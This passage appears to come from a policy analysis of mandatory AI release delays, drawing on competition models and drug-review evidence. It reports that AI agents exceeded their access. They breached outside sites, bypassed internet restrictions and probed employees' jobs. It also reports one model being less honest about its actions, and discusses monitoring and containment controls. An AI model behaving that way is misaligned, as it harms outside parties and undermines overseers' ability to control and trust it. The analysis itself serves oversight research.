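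OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. Its new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones minor. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing jobs. If OpenAI had released the model as soon as it passed the original tests, customers might have discovered these failures first. Internal use had also revealed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

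This argument is strongest for accidents that stay inside the company. A chatbot that gives bad advice to 500 employees can harm a limited number of people, but an agent that reaches the internet can harm people who have never used it. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. Internal use is safer when the developer can contain the model and somebody acts on the warning signs, but OpenAI did neither in time in the Hugging Face case.

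### Rules that cover training and testing

A rule could start the delay before internal use and let only testers use the model until the delay ends. The broad wording of "deploy" in some legal texts might already allow this. The delay would keep staff from using a model until testers had examined it, as Anthropic's 24-hour review briefly did for Mythos Preview. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, after agents had begun misbehaving in training. If the rule also banned testing, nobody would learn anything about the model during the delay.

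Requirements for containing the model during tests would address these accidents more directly. They could oblige developers to check that a test meant to be offline is offline, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor what it does. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic now asks outside testers for similar measures when they test models with limited safeguards. The commentary also argues that every attempt at a forbidden action, even a blocked one, should alert a person who investigates it.

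Some safeguards would defeat the purpose of a test. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer has to switch off the filters that stop it from hacking. Monitoring avoids this problem because the model can still attempt the task. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, although it made that judgement when it already understood the accident. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

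On 20 September, after the new controls were in place, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to another company's chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it was expected to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A containment rule would therefore have to specify who can stop a run and how quickly, as well as what to monitor.

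Conditions on training could reduce the tendency to cheat. OpenAI says it is rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This may not be enough, because OpenAI's reward system had already penalised the behaviour seen on 20 September. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* also reports that the company asked for changes to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

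### When developers stopped their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic went further than a release delay would have required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, try to break into them, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, as did much of the work on its next model, Astra.

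Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found signs that models had reached the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, but some high-risk parts remained on hold until there was a manual review or better monitoring.

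OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. One agent had exceeded its instructions by taking public information from the US financial regulator's site and posting it elsewhere. In its own report, OpenAI attributed the pause to the 20 September incident.

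Unlike a release delay, these pauses temporarily stopped the kind of work that had caused the accidents. Any lasting benefit still depends on what the developer fixes, as it does with a release delay. Both companies describe fixes, but neither has published accident rates from before and after its pause, so the lasting benefit is unknown. OpenAI says the changes were very costly and greatly delayed its research.

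Before OpenAI would end its September pause, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap in the internet restrictions, then try again to break the system. Toner similarly argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing AI development means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. For now, OpenAI sets these conditions itself and decides when it has met them, and outsiders have little way to check.

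## How competing developers respond to a mandatory delay

The calculations so far assume that a waiting period doesn't change when a developer finishes its model. A developer with rivals might instead finish earlier to make up for the wait, start the waiting period before the model is ready, or release the model first in a country with no such rule.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, uses a mathematical model of two competing firms to argue that any mandatory delay during which the system cannot be changed makes the public worse off. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi marks it as preliminary and incomplete. Its conclusion about delays does not follow from its equations, though it does hold for a firm that must release by a fixed date.

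### Two firms and one market

In Qi's model, both firms start work at time 0, and the quality of a system depends only on how long its developer works on it:

*q*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*gt*).

A system's quality, *q*, rises quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches 1. Releasing a system causes harm of (1 − *q*)², so harm falls as quality rises. The first firm to release takes 70% of the market and the second takes 30%, or each takes half if they release together. A firm's profit is its system's quality times its market share, multiplied by e^(−*rt*) because later profits are worth less. Qi's baseline sets *g* at 1 and *r* at 0.1.

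A firm whose rival has already released has no more reason to hurry. It releases at 2.40, when the gain from further improvement no longer exceeds the loss from waiting, and earns 0.215. A firm that goes first at time *t* earns 0.7 × e^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*)), which reaches 0.215 at about 0.38. A firm would rather be second until 0.38, after which each wants to release just before the other. Because neither can safely wait beyond that point, Qi concludes that both release at 0.38.

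For each firm, Qi takes half the quality of its system, subtracts the harm and applies the same discount. Welfare is the sum of the two results. It is highest if both firms release at 2.64, nearly seven times as late. The table gives Qi's ranking of the possible rules, with harm calculated from the formula above.

| Rule | Work on the system stops | Release | Harm per release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
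| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.005 | 0.705 |
| Voluntary commitments that firms keep | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.008 | 0.702 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.109 |
| No rule | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.587 |
| Delay of 0.19 with a frozen version | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.68 | −1.144 |

The tax makes firms pay for the harm but leaves them a reason to rush, so it closes only 54% of the gap between no rule and the best outcome. The delay ranks last because Qi expects firms to keep competing for the same release date. To release at 0.38 after a wait of 0.19, they would have to stop work at 0.19, so the public would get a worse system on the same date.

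### A mistake in the appendix

Qi's appendix gives a firm's profit under a delay as

e^(−*r*(*a* + *D*)) × *q*(*a*) × market share,

where *a* is the time at which the firm freezes its system and *D* is the length of the delay. The delay affects profit only through the factor e^(−*rD*). That factor is the same for a firm that leads and a firm that follows, so it cancels when a firm compares the two. Qi cancels it correctly and arrives at the condition for a market with no delay, which gives a freeze time of 0.38. Qi then states the answer as 0.38 − *D*, but nothing in the derivation supports the subtraction.

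Without the subtraction, the firms freeze at 0.38 as before and release at 0.57. Quality and harm per release stay the same, and each firm loses about 2% of its profit. Welfare is about −0.576, slightly better than the −0.587 with no rule, because a release at 0.38 does more harm than good in this model and the delay postpones that release. These corrected figures are not in the paper but come from putting the original freeze time (0.3835 before rounding) into its welfare formula.

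The claim that both firms release at 0.38 also conflicts with the stated profits. If both did, each would get half the market and earn 0.153, but a firm that expected its rival to release at 0.38 could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. The profits therefore suggest that one firm would release early and the other late. Welfare with no rule would then be about 0.06 instead of −0.587, and a delay for both firms would lower it by about 2%.

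Even the corrected model can't show whether a delay would reduce accidents, because it assumes that harm depends only on development time. It leaves out any faults testers might find during the delay and any preparations other people might make. It can only show whether firms would change their timetables. In the model, they would not if both firms face the same delay and compete only with each other.

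### When firms do freeze earlier

Qi's result does hold if a firm has to release by a particular date. A firm that must release by time 0.38 and faces a delay of 0.19 has to freeze its system at time 0.19, which raises harm per release from about 0.47 to 0.68.

Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to go public, tentatively as soon as the end of the year. A company might well want its best model on the market before investors price its shares.

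In Qi's formula, freezing a system earlier by *D* multiplies the harm by e^(2*gD*). The paper doesn't specify the unit of time. If the unit is a year, the waits proposed in Washington would have the following effects on a developer with a fixed release date.

| Required wait with a frozen version | Increase in harm per release |
|---|---|
| 21 days | 12% |
| 30 days | 18% |
| 45 days | 28% |
| 90 days | 64% |

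These percentages depend on an invented rate of improvement, but they illustrate the loss that outside testing would have to make up for. If the release date is fixed and the system must be frozen for the 45 days before it, the developer loses 45 days of its own work on the system. For the wait to reduce harm, outside testers would have to prevent more harm than that work would have. This is harder under a strict freeze, because the developer can't fix the problems they find until after release.

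The loss is large mainly for systems that were already rushed. If a firm that had planned to release at 2.40 froze its system 0.19 earlier, harm would also rise by nearly half, but only from 0.008 to 0.012.

A rival outside the rule does not necessarily have the same effect as a fixed date. Suppose a US law covers one firm, and its foreign competitor plans to release at 0.38. To release first, the covered firm would have to freeze its system at 0.19, and it would earn only 0.117 even with 70% of the market. With these numbers, it does better to let the competitor go first and release a much better system later, which would earn it 0.211. It would rush only if the first firm to release took more than about 81% of the market.

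The foreign firm could then slow down too. The covered firm has no reason to try to go first until a release date of 0.57, so the foreign firm can work until just before then, which lowers the harm from the first release from 0.47 to 0.32. The later system is no safer than without the rule, because its developer stops work at 2.40 either way. In this model, a rule that covers only one of the two firms makes the first system safer but gives the larger share of the market to the firm it doesn't cover, which American lawmakers are unlikely to find attractive. The benefit also requires that only one firm be uncovered, because two uncovered firms would race each other.

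In Qi's model, the first release comes earlier when there are more competitors. With a third firm, the two followers get 15% of the market each, so being second is worth less, and the first release moves from 0.38 to about 0.17. Qi concludes that breaking up a concentrated AI market could make its products less safe.

### Filing early

Qi accepts that a delay could work if firms may keep improving their systems during the wait, because release would then move from 0.38 to 0.38 + *D* and quality would improve. But this assumes that a firm starts the waiting period only when it would otherwise have released its system. If the rule lets it file an unfinished system, the firm can file at 0.19, keep working, and release at 0.38 as it would have without the rule. Any delay shorter than 0.38 then has no effect.

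A longer delay would have an effect. If *D* were 1, a firm that filed on its first day of work still couldn't release before time 1, when harm per release is 0.14. The delay would then act as a minimum development time, which is how Qi models a minimum quality standard. In this simple model, the measures at the top and bottom of the ranking can therefore differ only in when the clock starts and whether work may continue. Real developers would find it easier to meet a minimum development time than a quality standard without improving anything, since time spent on a model doesn't guarantee its quality.

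Developers could easily file early under a rule like the one in Senator Warner's bills, which let the developer choose the handover date, unless the final text also required access to later versions. A developer subject to a 45-day wait could hand over a half-trained version 60 days before its planned launch and keep training for 50 of them. The wait would not delay the launch, and the testers would spend most of their time on a version that nobody was going to use.

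A strict freeze prevents this, but a developer could respond by filing a new frozen version every week. After the first 45 days, it would always have a version between 45 and 51 days old that it could release whenever a rival launched something. It would have little reason to rush any single version, because another would follow a week later. But six or seven versions would be under review at any time, and the testers would have to divide their attention among them. Drafters could limit how many versions a developer may have under review at once.

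Regulators also have to decide whether to make filings public, which could let competitors verify each other's progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to build human-level AI, finds that such verification calms the race at first but can set off a sprint near the end. A developer that sees its rival about to win may release an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

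A release delay that covers every competitor weakens the incentive to rush. If one company files today under a 45-day rule, a competitor that hasn't filed can't release first, however fast it works. A competitor outside the rule still could, and it could learn from a public filing how long it has. Confidential filings wouldn't reveal the date, but employees talk and competitors would probably guess.

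### Why rivals might welcome a delay

A delay that applies to both competitors can also leave both better off. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system immediately or spend the first of two periods testing it. Unlike the firms in Qi's model, these firms can discover a fault during the wait and cancel the release.

Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe system costs its developer as much as a safe one earns in a period, and testing finds every fault. If only one firm deployed without testing, it would lose 0.10 on average in the first period (a 45% chance of earning 1, minus a 55% chance of losing 1). But if its system turned out to be safe, it would keep 70% of the market in the second period instead of half.

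The extra 20 percentage points matter only if both systems are safe, because otherwise there is no competitor to share the market with. If the firms' systems have the same faults, both are safe 45% of the time, and going first is worth 0.09. If their faults are independent, both are safe only 20% of the time, and going first is worth 0.04.

Two firms that deploy together share the market and therefore the loss, so each loses only 0.05 in the first period. If their systems have independent faults, deploying early isn't worth even that small loss, and both firms wait. If their systems have the same faults, each firm will deploy early if it expects the other to, and wait if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

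With the same faults, each firm's expected profit would be 0.175 if both deployed early and 0.225 if a rule kept both off the market for the first period. Neither firm could safely wait without some assurance that the other would wait too, and a mandatory delay would provide it. The benefit depends on good testing during the wait and on the rule covering both firms. Choi and colleagues find that if testing is poor, firms may hold back too long even without a rule, each hoping to learn from the other's release.

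Companies could promise each other to wait without a law requiring it. In Qi's model, two firms that both wait until time 2.40 earn 0.358 each, but a firm that breaks its promise and releases a moment earlier earns 0.501. The promise therefore holds only if breaking it is penalized. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause when safety measures lagged as evidence that such promises fail under competition.

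Developers may find it easier to keep a promise to delay a release if the promise lapses when a competitor releases first. After OpenAI dropped a planned model in September, the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released a major upgrade or another developer caught up. Anthropic would risk little under those terms, because it could respond to a competitor's launch. A fixed legal delay doesn't lapse this way, which makes it more reliable but puts developers who comply at a greater disadvantage if a competitor ignores it.

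### Evidence that developers race

Qi predicts that competing firms will release at about the same time, and cites four frontier models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2025. Qi says they came out within six days, but the dates in the paper run from 12 to 24 November, a span of thirteen days. The paper's earlier example of a cluster is GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3, which came out over the course of a year.

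Clusters of releases are also hard to interpret when models come out so often. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a Nikkei count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and adds at least 10 to 12 models and variants from the main US developers. At that pace, about six would come out in an average week even if no developer were reacting to another's releases.

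Accounts from inside the companies are better evidence. According to The Decoder, sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI when it cut the testing time for o3. Qi mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after a Google model overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had set its latest internal model to work on a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it.

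These accounts give one reason for a minimum wait. Competition can cut testing to a few days, whereas a 21-day rule would guarantee three weeks if testers have access throughout. A competitor covered by the same rule couldn't gain an advantage by giving its own testers less time. The accounts don't show how developers would respond to such a rule, because none of the developers they describe was subject to one.

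Developers don't always give in to competition. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, at a time when thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear lead. According to the Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and tended to continue tasks without asking permission. This also counts against Qi's assumption that more development always reduces harm, since OpenAI had worked longer on GPT-6.1 Astra and produced a less trustworthy model.

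### Releasing in other countries first

Qi expects firms based in a country with a mandatory delay to freeze their systems earlier and release worse ones, but offers no data. The available evidence is about a simpler response, releasing the model elsewhere first.

GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or the UK late or not at all. It tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation, and nine to causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

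Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, particularly the use of personal data in training, and none involved a fixed waiting period. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only after the study ended. In the first five months of 2026, no model released to the public elsewhere was late in either market. A clear rule that applies to everyone, such as a fixed number of days, may therefore deter developers less than uncertainty about what a regulator will accept.

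John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take delayed access into account when they design AI rules. A later release in one region has a mixed effect on accidents. Users elsewhere would encounter the model's faults first, and the developer could fix some of them before the model reached the waiting region. That region would be safer partly because other people had taken the risk. No country would get this benefit if all of them adopted the same wait.

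### Rivals that a national rule cannot reach

More than half of the September models that NDTV counted came from Chinese companies. A US rule could apply to a Chinese company that sells its service in the United States, but regulators would struggle to stop Americans from downloading open-weight models from servers abroad.

How much a mandatory delay helps competitors depends on how far behind they are. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. On that estimate, an American developer could complete any of the waits proposed in Washington before a foreign competitor caught up with the delayed model, though a 90-day wait might leave a lead of only a month.

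Some studies of early access leave out competing developers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that reduces cyberattacks by giving defenders a new system before the public, and finds that this remains the laboratory's best choice under a range of assumptions. But the laboratory controls what both attackers and defenders can do only because the model assumes that no competitor can release a similar system, whereas Project Glasswing had a rival within 16 days.

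*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that, for models whose weights a developer may publish, the defenders' head start should depend on milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a fixed number of days. It also recommends a new review when foreign developers release new weights, when running a model becomes much cheaper, or when people are found to have removed a model's safeguards.

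A release delay could likewise end early once an equivalent open-weight model was available. That would be reasonable for a delay meant to prevent misuse, because attackers could use the other model, but less so for one meant to prevent accidents. Testers can't learn how often an American model deletes the wrong files from the fact that a Chinese model is equally good at hacking, so they would still need the time.

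### The race inside the companies

Developers also continue to compete through internal use of their AI systems, which a release delay does not affect. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the critical moment comes when a company uses an AI system to automate its own AI research. If that system has the wrong goals, it can pass them on to its successors, and checking a dangerous successor before public release will probably come too late to intervene.

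The argument assumes more automation than companies have yet achieved, and it concerns catastrophe more than everyday accidents. But a delay could intensify competition in how companies use their models internally, because a company that has to wait 45 days to sell a new model can still use it to build the next one, and its competitors can do the same with theirs.

One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would impose a lag, nine months in the group's example, on the models that companies use internally for AI research. Unlike a release delay, this would slow the research itself. But nine months is longer than the leading country's estimated lead, so that country could fall behind if it adopted the lag and a foreign competitor ignored it. The proposal would therefore need international agreement far more than a 45-day wait on releases would.

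## What review times have done in medicine, software and driverless cars

Nobody appears to have measured whether a mandatory release delay changes the accident rate of AI systems. No country is known to have enforced a fixed delay, so researchers would have little to compare.

GovAI counted late releases in the EU and the UK but not accidents. Its cases would also be hard to use as a natural experiment. Before the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU, for example, European developers could already build applications on the model, so some Europeans were probably using it during the delay.

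Researchers have begun to check forecasts of a model's failures against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares predictions about GPT-5.4 Thinking with what happened after its release. The team registered the predictions before the release and revised them in April without looking at the outcomes. The revised forecasts beat a baseline on both registered comparisons, though one of the differences could easily be due to chance. The study also reports a failure rate from real use, and such figures are rare. GPT-5.2 made up facts 267.7 times per 100,000 replies, a figure the team had first registered as 74 by mistake. Collecting such rates for models with short and long waits before release would be a first step towards measuring the effect of delays, but researchers would still have to separate that effect from everything else that differs between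 models.

Until somebody does that, the closest evidence comes from products with longer records. Most of it concerns questions related to the effect of a release delay, such as what happens when reviewers hurry.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within 10 months and set a target of six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

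Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether these deadlines led the FDA to approve drugs that needed more study. They originally reported that 14% of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and 3% of all others, later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

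The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five boxed warnings, but replied that the agency's own records were missing "a whole bunch" of them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a handful of errors can change the result a lot. After the correction, the rate for drugs approved near the deadline was three times the rate for the others, down from nearly five times.

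Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs. By July 2016, the FDA had added boxed warnings to 30 of them, and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. Neither approval timing nor the number of trial patients predicted which drugs would get warnings or be withdrawn.

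A sample with so few bad outcomes could miss a moderate effect. Nardinelli, an author of both critical papers, was also the FDA economist who answered Carpenter in 2008, so the agency was to some extent defending its own deadlines, while Carpenter had his earlier finding to defend.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found similar patterns around informal deadlines in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. Nearly 19% of approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and those drugs had more reported adverse effects too.

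Cohen and colleagues think that regulators hurry to finish pending reviews in December. They checked two other explanations, but December's drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not appear to time their applications to get a lenient December review. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, the drugs approved that month had even more reported adverse effects.

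The reports are imperfect evidence. Many adverse effects go unreported, and a popular drug attracts more reports because more people take it. The US finding held when the analysis controlled for how widely people used each drug, but it was only borderline statistically significant with the fullest set of controls for disease and year. The European finding was stronger.

To reduce the rush, Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", which they haven't tested. Regulators would briefly delay the release of drugs they approved in a busy December and use the time to look at them again in early January.

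All these studies concern deadlines, which set a maximum time for review, while a release delay sets a minimum. A drug approved in its ninth month had spent longer under review than one approved in its fifth, so the danger appears to come from rushing the decision at the end. This matters most for a rule that sets a maximum, like the US executive order. If several developers submitted models at once, testers might rush through the last few. Senator Warner's July bill would put less pressure on officials because it wouldn't require them to reach a verdict, but the testers' guaranteed time with the model would still end after 21 days.

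### Long and short reviews

Drugs that spend longer under review do not have fewer safety problems afterwards. Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, the FDA issued 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, and three products were withdrawn for safety reasons, according to HealthDay. These events affected 32% of the products.

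*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) found that products reviewed in under 200 days had 54% fewer safety events than the rest. Products approved near a deadline had 90% more than other products, which is independent support for Carpenter's finding. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, a later study by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, measured how soon the FDA first took safety action on a drug. AJMC reports that for drugs reviewed for more than 400 days, the first action came in about a sixth of the time it took for other drugs.

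A likelier explanation for these results is that reviewers pass straightforward drugs quickly and spend longer on the ones that worry them, not that review makes drugs more dangerous. The studies adjust for some differences between drugs, but they can't show how another 100 days of review would have affected the same drug. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that Downing and colleagues advised caution.

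In contrast, a study of high-risk heart devices found that longer reviews went with fewer adverse events, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. If reviewers also spend longer on devices that worry them, that would tend to link longer reviews with more adverse events, which makes the finding somewhat more persuasive. But the number of adverse event reports also depends on how many patients receive each device.

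A change in the law provides a better comparison because it shortens reviews for easy and difficult drugs alike. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no statistically significant difference in boxed warnings. Nardinelli also co-wrote this paper. Medicine changed in other ways over the same years, so the comparison can't rule out some harm from faster review. Begosh and colleagues also found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to receive a warning, which is consistent with heavy use exposing problems sooner.

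Many harms would appear only after a much longer wait than anyone has proposed for AI. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, about 17 times as long as a 90-day delay. According to MDedge, most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000.

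Problems appear sooner in cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 of these drugs. The FDA later took safety action on 36, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added warnings to the label, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The study did not compare them with cancer drugs given ordinary approval, so it does not show how many of these problems came from the faster route.

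These timescales don't apply directly to AI. Drugs reach patients gradually and some harms take a long time to develop, whereas a popular model may have more users in its first week than most drugs ever have. In both cases, though, enough people need to use the product in realistic conditions.

Optometry Times (2025) reported on a study of 950 FDA-cleared medical devices that use AI. Of the recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product resembles one already on sale. The researchers blamed a lack of testing on real people before sale and perhaps commercial pressure to launch. Their explanation supports requiring trials before clearance, which would take time, but gives little reason to think a delay without trials would help much.

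### What patients lose by waiting

Until 1962, US law had something close to a release delay for drugs. A company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180 days. The 1962 law instead required the company to show that the drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

The old rule had one famous success. The FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in September 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, and each new submission restarted the 60-day clock. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The wait protected most Americans because the harm appeared in other countries, where people were already taking thalidomide. If every country had waited at the same time, Kelsey would have learned much less from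 the extra year.

The number of new drugs reaching the US market fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterwards. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) attributed most of the fall to the law. It estimated that patients lost about as much as they would from a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases, even after subtracting what they saved by not buying ineffective drugs.

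Peltzman's estimate depends on what would have happened without the law. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made everyone more cautious. The law also required new evidence, which a simple delay would not. A 45-day delay would be unlikely to stop many AI models from being released at all, so Peltzman's result is much stronger evidence against heavy approval requirements than against short waits.

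In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to new drugs. They estimated that drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years, which would make the benefits of faster review at least two and a half times the harm.

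The harm estimate was deliberately high for the withdrawn drugs but left out drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. The benefit estimate began as a sum of money, based on sales and what buyers were willing to pay, and was then converted into years of life. Patients often don't know how well a drug works when they buy it, so the converted figure could be quite inaccurate.

Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed December approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. The lower figure comes from about 18,500 additional reports of adverse effects, 7.6% of which were deaths. They attributed all of those deaths to the rush, which is hard to confirm for any individual patient. They say they can't tell whether rushed approval did more harm than good, because they had no measure of the patients it helped.

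Slow approval may also discourage research. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, found that companies spent less on research when FDA approval took longer. This is a correlation, so the delays may not have caused the lower spending. The center recommends shorter reviews with more monitoring after launch.

Some doctors recommend a much longer wait, imposed by prescribers instead of regulators. Koenig, writing for a drug industry newsletter, reported that Lasser and Wolfe, who co-wrote a study on faster approvals, advised against prescribing most drugs less than seven years old unless they were breakthroughs. This could protect an individual patient, but if every doctor followed the advice, few people would take a new drug in its first seven years and its harms would take longer to appear.

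Three differences limit how far any of this applies to AI.

- A drug is a fixed product. Reviewers can change its dose or label, but they can't repair the molecule. An AI developer can often repair a model during the wait, unless the rule requires a frozen version.
- Drug reviewers usually have trials that compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. AI testers rarely have anything as good, so they know less about the benefits that a delay would postpone.
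- An AI company can change a model on its own servers within hours, whereas a new drug warning has to reach thousands of doctors. This makes a delay less valuable for faults that the developer can patch quickly. It doesn't help with open-weight models or with accidents that nobody can undo.

### Faster releases of Firefox

Software companies have experimented with release times far more freely than drug regulators have. In 2011 Mozilla went from spending a year or more on each major version of its Firefox browser to releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change.

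After Mozilla shortened its release cycle, users did not report significantly more bugs per version after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. But the new versions crashed sooner after users opened them. These mixed results give little support to the idea that a shorter cycle simply means worse software.

The study covers one product in transition, and each rapid-release version contained fewer changes than the old versions did. Smaller changes are easier to test and reverse. A frontier developer that released small updates every six weeks might get some of the same advantage, but one that released a completely new model that often would not.

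Mozilla also kept a waiting period. A rapid-release version normally spent about 12 weeks in two public test channels before general release, and developers could fix it during that time. Mozilla could still release every six weeks because several versions moved through the channels at once and volunteers were using the software throughout.

Surveys of other software teams by DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software, have long shown a similar pattern, in which teams that release more often also tend to have fewer failed changes. Good engineering probably explains part of this, since a team with strong automated tests can release quickly and still catch mistakes. A rule requiring daily releases would not give a weaker team those tests, and a 45-day wait would likewise not make a careless AI developer careful.

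The result also depends on how researchers count failures. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates how AI-written code affects software teams, and proposes checking the results against real data by linking a failure to a release if it appears within seven days. That limit is reasonable for a website that stops working, but it would have missed an OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, because OpenAI took 54 days to discover it.

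The proposal also calls for recording how large each change was, how much automated testing the team had and whether the team could return to the previous version. A study of AI release delays would need much the same information. Without it, researchers might mistake the effect of a small update or a quick withdrawal for the effect of the delay.

Patching can introduce new problems. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent in commercial use that its owner updated on 12 April. In the next two batches of reviewed conversations, its overall score improved slightly, but its rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The update may have added a new kind of failure while fixing old ones, or a defect in the recordings could explain the rise. The scores aren't enough to tell which. An average can improve while the worst outcomes become more common, so a rule that exempts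 every update from review carries some risk.

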